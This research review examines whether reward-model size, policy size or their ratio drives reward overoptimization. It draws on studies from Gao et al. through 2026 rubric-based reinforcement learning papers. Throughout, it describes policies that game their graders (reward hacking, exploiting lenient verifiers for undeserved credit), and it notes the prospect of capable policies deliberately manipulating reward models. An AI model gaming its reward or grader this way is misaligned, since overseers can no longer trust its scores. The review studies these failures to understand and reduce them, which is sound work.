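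The finding that larger policies don't overoptimize more applies to comparisons at equal KL distances. At equal training steps, the ratio reading would fit the results even less well, because the larger policy moved less per step. At an equal gain in proxy reward, however, the larger policy overoptimized somewhat more. It gained less proxy reward at each KL distance, so it had to move further to reach the same gain, and the proxy–gold gap is wider at larger distances. But the larger policy also started from a higher score, so comparing the two at an equal level of proxy reward could reverse the order again.

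Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so a larger policy cannot use its extra capacity to search for the reward model's flaws. Only the reinforcement learning runs can test whether a larger policy would do this.

The KL distance for best-of-n also came from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, whose error depends on the policy. Beirami and colleagues proved that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. At n = 1,000, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no answer has a probability above about one in 20 million. Long answers are usually less likely than that, but a short one such as "A sponge" surely is not. If the larger policy puts more probability on a few good short answers, best-of-n moved it less than the formula implies, and the two policies were not at quite the same distance. The reinforcement learning runs don't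 have this problem.

A mismatch between the reward models' training data and the larger policy's answers would have increased that policy's overoptimization and made the ratio seem to matter more. Such a mismatch therefore can't explain why the difference between the two policies was so small.

The experiment's most serious limit is the capability of its models. Gao and colleagues distinguish ordinary overoptimization, in which training drifts towards answers that the reward model happens to overrate, from an adversarial form in which the policy manipulates the reward model. They did not expect to see the adversarial form because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They thought it entirely plausible that later systems would be, and warned that the fitted laws may then break down. The warning applies especially to the comparison of policy sizes, because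 a policy that can work out what its reward model overlooks would benefit from being more capable than that model. Neither GPT-3 policy could do this, so the result leaves open the case that most worries people who hold the capability-gap view.

### Later work on the same design

Commenters on the forum post mainly discussed the KL penalty, the use of KL distance as a measure, and how to interpret the two coefficients. They paid little attention to policy size, and the first replications did not vary it.

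Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, recreated the experiment with openly available models. They used a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. They reproduced the original pattern qualitatively. Larger reward models again led to better final gold rewards, with 25% of the labels deliberately made wrong to imitate disagreement among human labelers. The policy always had 1.4 billion parameters, so the ratio of reward model size to policy size ranged from 0.005 to 0.93. As in the original sweep, the reward model's absolute size and its relative size changed together.

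Coste and colleagues trained policies against the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 because those policies changed more slowly. Stopping every run at 3,000 steps would have made the largest reward model look more robust partly because the policy had done less to exploit it.

Coste and colleagues found another way to make a reward model more robust besides enlarging it. They trained five copies with different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores as the reward, which eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n. This added to the benefit of a larger model, so parameter count alone does not determine how robust a reward model is. They did not test whether ten reward models of 10 million parameters would beat one of 100 million, which a commenter had asked the OpenAI team. The team guessed that a simple combination would do a lot worse.

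Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, saw the same rise and fall of gold reward with a policy and a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters each, averaged over three runs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found it with 12,600 answers per prompt, in some cases even without wrong labels. The pattern also appears without a learned reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where graders check answers against written criteria, gold reward on medical questions peaked around step 240 and then fell while the proxy kept rising. These studies are strong evidence that gold reward rises and then falls, but they don't add to the comparison between policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

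More recent work has varied the policy size, with mixed results. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the same weak verifier at similarly rising rates, much as the 2022 result would suggest. Raychev and colleagues saw their largest policy peak far earlier than the others under a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. They measured training steps instead of KL distance, but that difference alone does not obviously reconcile their finding with the 2022 result, because the larger policy in the OpenAI experiment moved less per step.

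## Experiments in which reward model and policy grow together

If only the ratio of reward model size to policy size matters, overoptimization should stay constant when both models grow by the same factor. Two experiments, from 2022 and 2024, scaled the models together. The 2024 experiment is simpler because a single network served as both reward model and policy.

### One network in both roles

The method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the formula behind Gao and colleagues' Bayesian explanation, which gives the best policy under a KL penalty:

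π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty, unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' fitted laws. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

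The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer y_w to the rejected answer y_l is then

σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Training minimizes the same loss as for an ordinary reward model, but it adjusts the policy itself. The quantity β log(π/π_ref), called the implicit reward, is high for answers that the policy has become more likely to generate.

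Suppose β is 0.1, and training has multiplied the chosen answer's probability by ten and halved the rejected one's. Their implicit rewards are 0.23 and −0.07, so the model predicts that people prefer the chosen answer 57% of the time. A prediction of 73% requires a reward difference of 1, so training would have to multiply the odds between the two answers by e^10, or about 22,000, from their starting value. With β at 0.5, the factor would be only 7.4. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from its starting point, and experimenters use β to set a KL budget.

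Since the reward model and the policy are the same network, the ratio of their sizes is always 1.

### Larger networks overoptimized less

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how overoptimization would appear under its method, DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, and SLiC, which stops widening the margin once it is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each model size and loss function.

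To measure true quality, the team had GPT-4 Turbo compare each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones, and recorded how often it preferred the policy's. The experiment had no separate proxy reward to plot against a gold reward.

Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. With wide KL budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter networks performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter network showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately and moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones at the same β. The 6.9-billion-parameter network was less prone to overoptimization, and showed little or none with IPO.

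Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. Their best-of-n law, which is quadratic in d (the square root of KL distance), fit about as well, so the data don't favor either law.

If only the ratio mattered, the three sizes would perform the same, so these results count against that view. The win rates are noisy, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points for 256 posts, but the small network did worse under every loss. Its lower win rates are weaker evidence than its early decline, because larger networks write better summaries even before preference training. In *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters beat human-written summaries 26.8% and 35.2% of the time before any preference training, as judged by a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model.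 Some of the small network's extra damage at a given β must also be due to it moving further from its starting policy.

The small network may have done worse because it relied more on answer length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length predicted an answer's implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter network than in the two larger ones, and they suggest that networks with limited capacity rely more on simple features. This would make the small network a cruder grader, which fits the absolute-size reading. But grading accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in performance, because among networks of the same size, those whose implicit reward agreed with more of the human choices did not write better summaries.

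In terms of the earlier equation, the experiment shows only that a + b is negative. Better reward models could explain this, but it is also possible that a is zero and larger policies are less prone to overoptimization. More DPO runs of this kind would not show which explanation is right.

### Why an implicit reward may fail differently

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers, including some that the reward model overrates. DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy generates no answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues therefore propose a different cause for the decline: the comparisons leave the probabilities of most answers undetermined.

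They illustrate this with a prompt that has only three possible answers. Suppose all three are equally likely at the start, one labeler prefers the first answer to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy makes those two answers equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% satisfies this, but so does one that gives each of them 1% and the third answer 98%, although nobody has judged the third answer. A separate reward model would also have to estimate how good the third answer is, but the policy would move towards it only if the estimate was high.

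A small network trained on a single comparison in a toy problem shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data under all three losses. Larger language models may do better under DPO because they generalize better to such sequences. That advantage might be smaller with a separate reward model.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found direct evidence that separate and implicit reward models generalize differently. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with the same comparisons and loss. The implicit ones did worse on paraphrased or translated answers but as well or better on mathematics and code. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which can be similar for two wordings of the same idea. An implicit reward depends more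 on the exact words, and raising it for one wording can leave it unchanged or even lower it for another.

Razin and colleagues also found that a model can be much better at grading than at writing. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit each point in a graph once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model could not produce any valid routes itself. Keeping the parameter ratio at 1 therefore doesn't keep the capability gap constant. If grading skill grows faster with size than writing skill, the gap account also predicts less overoptimization in larger models. Rafailov and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against the parameter-ratio account than against the gap account.

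Other work from 2024 suggests that scale alone does not fix the weaknesses of single-network training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the IPO loss both to a fixed set of comparisons, as Rafailov and colleagues did, and to fresh answers ranked by a separate preference model. Quality rose and then fell in both cases, but the peak was higher with fresh answers on all four datasets. Larger policies did not remove the difference. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and found that, at both sizes, making the preferred answers more probable did not necessarily improve performance. Neither study measured whether the damage from overoptimization shrinks as a single network grows.

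### Separate models of up to 52 billion parameters

An earlier experiment at Anthropic used separate networks for the policy and the reward model, so the peculiarities of implicit rewards don't affect it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants on the choices of hired workers. Their policies and reward models, which they call preference models, came in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

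The researchers had no gold model, so they split the comparisons in half and trained one set of preference models on each half. They then trained each policy against a model from the first set and scored it with models from the second. If the first model's score kept rising while the scores from the second set lagged, the policy was probably exploiting errors specific to the first model.

Bai and colleagues ran two series of policies, one in which each policy trained against a preference model of its own size and another in which every policy trained against the 52-billion-parameter preference model. Gao and colleagues, contrasting this work with their own, mention only that Bai and colleagues scaled the policy with the reward model. But comparing the two series also shows how changing the preference model affects a policy of fixed size.

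Policies trained against small preference models of their own size eventually performed poorly when scored by a 52-billion-parameter model. This suggests that a is negative. It also supports the benefit of larger preference models better than the evidence Bai and colleagues emphasize for their conclusion that "larger preference models are more robust". They compared test models of different sizes and found that the larger ones' scores rose more steeply with policy size. The test models never served as the reward, so this shows that large models separate good policies from bad ones more sharply, not that they withstand optimization better. Part of the difference in steepness could also come from the scale of the scores, since the team adjusted each model's average score but not its spread.

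The series with the 52-billion-parameter preference model varies only the policy. The two halves' scores agreed early in training and eventually diverged at every policy size. When the same preference models trained and evaluated all the policies, the score rose at about the same rate with the square root of KL distance, whatever the policy's size. This resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy did not optimize more against the reward model. But the pattern holds mainly early in training, before overoptimization sets in. No policy was larger than the preference model, so the series could not have shown an effect that appears only when the policy is larger.

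The matched series probably exaggerates the benefit of size. Almost all the comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which made the small policies' answers unfamiliar to every preference model. Training was less stable for the small policies, and the team cut some runs short. Bai and colleagues call the robustness experiments "not conclusive" because preference models trained on the two halves may share errors, and a policy that exploited a shared error would score well on both.

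In a later run where the policy and preference model both had 52 billion parameters, the preference model's scores still substantially overstated how much workers preferred the trained assistant. Much of this gap came from differences between the training prompts and the workers' real conversations, so it doesn't measure overoptimization alone.

### The same model family, scaled separately

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested policies larger than their reward model, which the Anthropic experiment did not. They used Pythia models of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In their main method, online DPO, the policy writes two summaries, a separate reward model ranks them, and the policy is trained on that ranking with the DPO loss. Because the reward model is separate, its size can differ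 from the policy's, as in Raychev and colleagues' later experiments with separate judges.

With the policy fixed at 410 million parameters, policies trained with larger reward models reached the same win rate at a smaller KL distance. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe this as reduced overoptimization, in line with Gao and colleagues. It is evidence that a is negative, although reaching a given quality at a smaller KL distance is not quite the same as starting to decline at a larger one.

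They then fixed the reward model at 410 million parameters and enlarged the policy. They were mainly interested in making training faster by letting a policy learn from answers that an older version of itself wrote, although such answers are less useful. They varied how out of date the answers were, with up to 64 updates between fresh batches. The 410-million-parameter policy ended far from its best results at 16 and 32 updates, whereas the 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed fairly close to its best even at 64.

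That policy was nearly seven times the size of its reward model, so on the ratio reading it should have suffered more from overoptimization. Its greater tolerance for old answers shows no sign of this, but tolerating old answers is different from resisting overoptimization. Every run lasted only 256 updates with a restraint on KL distance, which may have been too little optimization for a decline to appear. The larger policy also started with a win rate of 35.2%, against 25.4% for the smallest, so a high final win rate could hide a drop from its peak. Longer runs with the same pairs of models, tracking the gold score throughout, would have tested the ratio reading directly.

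## One size changed at a time in models of 7 to 200 billion parameters

Noukhovitch and colleagues' largest policy had 2.8 billion parameters. Three later experiments used larger models and changed one size at a time. A team at Nvidia varied only the reward model's size, a team at Scale AI trained policies of three sizes against the same verifier, and researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI varied each size in turn.

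### Larger reward models with the same policy

For *Nemotron-Cascade*, the Nvidia team trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from Qwen2.5 language models, then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The team tested the resulting policies on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult user requests, and scored them with and without style control, which separates the substance of an answer from stylistic features such as length.

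The 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the policy with the best style-controlled score. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter one scored substantially worse with style control than without it, which means that much of its apparent quality was style. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the small reward model, but answer length was much more stable with the largest one. The largest reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. On programming tasks, results differed by less than 1% between reward models.

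Training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model also tended to collapse. The team stabilized training by changing how it averaged the loss and squeezing the rewards into the range −1 to 1. The second change moved the best checkpoint before collapse from step 550 to step 950. The ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-controlled score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. The extra training may have improved the policy's style but worsened its substance, although differences this small could be noise.

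These results are good evidence that a larger reward model is harder to exploit, at sizes closer to those that developers use. Because the sweep used a single policy, the results can't show whether absolute size or the ratio matters. The ratio of reward model size to policy size ran from 1 to about 10, so the sweep also didn't test policies larger than their reward models.

Nvidia's next system used a much larger reward model, with 235 billion parameters, and still adjusted the reward for length. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality. The stated aim was to limit how much text the policy generates, which is partly about cost, so the bonus doesn't show that the larger reward model overrated long answers.

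In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua and Zhipu also compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data, by using each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. They did this with PPO, which the 2022 OpenAI experiment used, and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Before this training, the policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

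| Algorithm | Answers sampled per prompt | Score with the 9-billion reward model | Score with the 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model did better in every row, but its advantage shrank from 1.2–1.6 points to 0.6–0.8 when the policy sampled more answers. But on AlignBench, a benchmark of how well Chinese-language models serve users, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better on the general tasks left after the team removed the reasoning questions. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model overfitted noise in the preference data, but they did not test this.

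The AlignBench result is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's ArenaHard scores, which also measure general helpfulness. Unlike Nvidia, Hou and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences together with labels marking solutions as correct or incorrect, so the extra parameters may have helped mainly with recognizing correct solutions. In any case, a larger reward model does not protect a policy equally well on every kind of task.

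### Larger policies with the same reward model

Hou and colleagues then varied the policy from 9 to 200 billion parameters, keeping the reward model at either 32 or 200 billion and the training strategy unchanged. They measured the average gain on three benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and science. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the gain fell steadily from 4.4% to 1.9% as the ratio of reward model size to policy size fell from 3.6 to 0.16. This trend appears to support the view that the ratio matters.

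The largest policy still finished better than it started, so its smaller gain does not by itself show overoptimization. The team did not compare when each policy's benchmark scores peaked during training.

Larger policies may have had less left to learn. Suppose training removes 10% of any policy's errors. A policy that starts with 56% accuracy then gains 4.4 points, and one that starts with 81% accuracy gains 1.9 points. These starting accuracies are invented, but they reproduce the observed decline even if the reward model works equally well for both policies. In the 2022 OpenAI experiment, the larger policy also gained less than the smaller one, but it did not overoptimize sooner.

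The gains also shrank as policies grew under the 200-billion-parameter reward model, which was at least as large as every policy. Under the threshold version of the ratio reading, policy size should not have mattered in that case. A lack of room to improve would explain the decline under both reward models, as would the full ratio reading, in which any increase in policy size does harm. A control run on the correct answers for each policy size could have distinguished the two explanations.

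Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward models limited the gains. Two of their other results complicate this explanation. When a reward model picked the best of several answers from the 9-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on reasoning tasks rose much more than it did after training with the same number of answers. The reward model could therefore identify better answers than the trained policy usually gave, so its errors were not the only limit. When the team trained on more prompts, the gap between reward and quality widened, because the reward kept rising while performance on mathematics and programming levelled off but did not decline.

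*Nemotron-Cascade* contains a similar small comparison, in which Nvidia trained final policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters with the same 72-billion-parameter reward model. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v5, the smaller policy improved by 10.7 points to 70.3% and the larger one by 9.1 points to 75.2%. They eliminated nearly the same share of their earlier errors, 26% and 27%. On the 2025 AIME, however, the smaller policy eliminated about 12% of its errors and the larger one only 4%. Adjusting for the starting score can therefore remove the apparent effect of policy size on one benchmark and leave it on another, even when the policies differ in size by less than a factor of two.

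### Measuring undeserved credit

The Scale AI experiment measured exploitation of the grader more directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. A verifier judged which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier credited.

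The team used two OpenAI models as verifiers, a weak one that is cheap to run (GPT-4o mini) and a strong one that costs substantially more (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same answers against the same criteria but was not used in training. On the starting policy's medical answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

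When a policy's reward rises, some of the increase reflects better answers and some reflects mistakes by the verifier. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the verifier credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. The exploitation rate is then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

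Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. All the panel models accept the first and reject the second, and they disagree about the third. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The third criterion does not count as exploited because one panel model's vote is enough to clear it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds.

The measure leaves out credit that the starting policy already received by mistake. A value of 60% means that 60% of the credit the policy gained during a stretch of training is undeserved. Because the measure is a share, it doesn't show how much undeserved credit has built up in total.

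The exploitation rate of a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against the weak verifier rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The damage from the weak verifier also appeared on an outside test, HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained against the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained against the strong verifier improved until about step 350 and then held steady.

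Some damage remained even with the strong verifier, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel's models compared medical answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts, even though training had used the strong verifier. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. A larger verifier may apply such a rubric more accurately, but it cannot penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out.

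### Three policy sizes under one weak verifier

In an appendix, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. They kept the weak verifier, the prompts, the panel and the training settings the same. All three policies, including the original, came from the Qwen2.5 family. The exploitation rate started near 39% for every policy and rose by about 25 percentage points.

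The panel rated the larger policies' answers higher, while all three policies earned similar rewards from the weak verifier. The gap between the verifier's score and the panel's was therefore smaller for the larger policies, the opposite of what the ratio reading predicts. The team matched the policies by training step instead of KL distance, which is a weakness because a larger policy may move less per step. But the 32-billion-parameter policy's reward from the verifier was about as high as the others', so a lack of optimization probably doesn't explain why its exploitation rate was no higher.

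The peaks do not suggest that the ratio matters either. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one. Step 400 was the last checkpoint of the largest policy's run, so its true peak may have come later. The order means little, because the scores fell by less than 2% from their peaks and a small fluctuation could move a peak by many steps. Still, if relative size had a strong effect, the largest policy should have peaked early.

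How large an effect the ratio reading predicts here depends on the sizes of the verifiers. OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count of GPT-4o mini, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o mini* notes, but it told TechCrunch that the model was roughly the size of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, according to DeepLearning.AI's news item *Mini but Mighty*. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion total parameters for the strong verifier.

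If these figures are right, the strong verifier is about 15 times the size of the weak one, and by the end of training its exploitation rate in medicine was about 45 points lower. The largest policy was 4.6 times the size of the smallest, which on a logarithmic scale is 57% of a factor of 15. If the ratio is what matters, and size explains the whole difference between the verifiers, the largest policy's exploitation rate should have ended about 25 points above the smallest policy's, at around 90%. Instead, the two policies' rates rose by about the same amount.

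The threshold version does little better. If GPT-4o mini, the verifier, has about 8 billion parameters, the two larger policies were bigger than it, so the threshold version also predicts a clear rise in exploitation between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

This calculation is rough because the two verifiers differ in more than size. The strong one is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters to process each piece of text. By that count, it is probably smaller than the weak verifier, in which case neither grader size nor the ratio can explain why it was so much harder to exploit. The experiment is therefore evidence that the choice of grader matters more than policy size, but weaker evidence for any particular effect of a grader's parameter count.

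### A second comparison with the same verifier

*Rubric Dropout*, another paper from Scale AI, provides a check with smaller policies from the newer Qwen3 family. It mainly studies a method that randomly leaves out some of the rubric's criteria during training, but it also includes ordinary runs at three policy sizes. GPT-4o mini was again the training verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the gold score. The late scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600, and all scores are percentages from benchmarks outside the training data.

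| Questions | Policy size (billions) | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Drop | Late proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.7 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 3.5 | 50.0 |
| Medical | 4 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 4.7 | 46.9 |
| Medical | 8 | 31.2 | 28.2 | 3.0 | 40.3 |
| Science | 1.7 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 15.9 | 48.1 |
| Science | 4 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 21.6 | 46.6 |
| Science | 8 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 17.1 | 37.2 |

Every policy got worse after its peak, and in both subjects the drop was largest for the middle-sized policy. The proxy–gold gap shrank as the policy grew, as it did in the other Scale AI experiment.

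The smaller gap does not necessarily mean that larger policies exploited the verifier less. A better policy leaves fewer criteria unmet, so a lenient verifier has fewer opportunities to give undeserved credit. On the science questions, GPT-4o mini credited roughly 74%, 80% and 75% of the criteria that the gold judge rejected, in order of policy size. By that measure, the verifier was about equally lenient with all three policies, which is close to what the absolute-size reading predicts.

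The two experiments are not fully independent, because both used the same weak verifier, similar rubrics and Qwen policies. *Rubric Dropout* compares policies at equal training steps and has one run per condition. Policy size varies less than fivefold within each experiment, so neither can rule out a weak effect, or one that begins when a policy is many times larger than its grader.

### What the panel could have missed

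Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Their error bars reflect only variation across evaluation prompts, so they do not show how much a second run might have differed. The claim that all three policy sizes behaved alike rests on three curves that happened to rise by similar amounts.

The panel is also imperfect. The team compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using answers written by earlier GPT-4 models. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally and reaches 100 when agreement is perfect. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong verifier scored about the same, 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. When the panel unanimously rejects something that the strong verifier credited, the panel may therefore be the one in error, and such cases could make up part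 of the strong verifier's exploitation rate of 15% to 21%.

The comparison between policy sizes would be distorted if larger policies made subtler mistakes, but not by errors that affect all policies equally. When a mistake fools the verifier and one member of the panel, the policy's credit counts as deserved, so a policy that made more such mistakes would seem to exploit the verifier less than it did. The panel's models are far more capable than GPT-4o mini, so this is less of a concern than with the 2022 experiment's small gold model.

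The team classified 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and found three types of mistake, each accounting for roughly a third. The verifier credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, read something into the answer that was not there, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. All these cases came from the 7-billion-parameter policy, so they cannot show whether the weak verifier made the same kinds of mistakes with the larger policies.

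## Whether stronger models make errors that weaker graders miss

Even before any training, a grader may accept a larger share of wrong answers from a stronger policy than from a weaker one, because stronger models tend to write orderly answers with few obvious slips. This is the best reason to expect a policy's strength to matter, and researchers can test it by having models grade one another's answers.

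### Fifteen models grading one another

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both policies and verifiers. The questions came from twelve benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 questions), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in natural language (901). Each verifier read a question and an answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict, without seeing the correct answer.

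Two rates describe how well a verifier does:

true-positive rate = correct answers accepted / all correct answers

true-negative rate = wrong answers rejected / all wrong answers

The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, is one minus the true-negative rate.

Strong policies make most of their mistakes on hard problems, which could distort a comparison of true-negative rates between policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore sampled 64 answers to each problem from every policy and compared the rates only on problems that every policy got wrong at least once.

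As a verifier in mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the incorrect answers by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B (true-negative rates of 0.68 and 0.17). True-negative rates fell as policies got stronger in all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers. In mathematics, the trend also held with two other grading prompts and with a 235-billion-parameter verifier. True-positive rates were mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly as policies got stronger.

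Skill explains the Qwen2.5-72B result better than parameter counts do. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, was more than twice the size of the stronger policy, Qwen3-32B, so the threshold version of the ratio reading predicts no difference between the two policies. But Qwen3-32B is a newer model, and it solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics problems, against about 40% for Qwen2.5-72B. The gap account predicts trouble when a policy is better at mathematics than its verifier, as Qwen3-32B was.

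Some of the drop from 0.68 to 0.17 may come from resemblance between the verifier and the policy, rather than from the policy's strength. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and Llama-3.1-8B comes from a different one. Resemblance can't explain the whole trend, because verifiers from other families show it too, but it could exaggerate individual comparisons. To account for this, *Verification Mirage* (2026), which has six models grade one another on questions about medical images, estimates separate effects for the verifier, for the policy and for a model grading itself. The same analysis of the larger grid would better isolate the effect of the policy's strength.

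### Why the errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a problem that asks for the probability that two people, each picking one of the first six primes at random, get an even sum. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including those with an odd sum, and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, detected the contradiction and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case in which both people pick 2 and so got 25/36, though its other steps were sound. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer, although it had found the correct one while grading Llama's attempt.

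To check whether this was typical, the team had GPT-4.1-mini search nearly 99,000 wrong answers for surface-level errors (self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers). Stronger policies made fewer of these errors. This fits the explanation, but a correlation across fifteen policies does not prove that verifiers are catching surface errors.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing judges' verdicts with and without the reasoning behind an answer. On grade-school math, the reasoning misled a weak judge into accepting a wrong answer in 3.0% of cases and a strong judge in 0.6%. Plausible reasoning can therefore get wrong answers accepted, especially by weaker judges.

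The pattern may not carry over to proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, compared the failed proofs of GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, with those of the weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Faulty reasoning steps and structural gaps accounted for 30% of GPT-5.5's failures and 56% of the weaker model's. GPT-5.5 more often misread the problem or chose a wrong approach. When the two models graded other proofs, most of the flawed proofs they accepted had reasoning or structural errors. If a wrong approach is easier to spot, a stronger model's bad proofs could even be easier to reject. But the grading results are counts of missed errors, not the rate at which graders miss each type, so they leave the question open.

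### Harder problems and better verifiers

Zhou and colleagues rated each problem's difficulty by how often the fifteen models solved it. On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers, often because they worked out their own answer and got it wrong. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected. Two models that reason at length before answering caught more errors on easier problems, but they caught fewer errors from stronger policies.

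Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at grading answers. The correlation between solving and grading accuracy was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, where it exceeded 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, grading accuracy levelled off at about 65%, with correct and wrong answers weighted equally. On the easiest problems, models that solved nearly everything could still differ by about 10 percentage points in grading accuracy.

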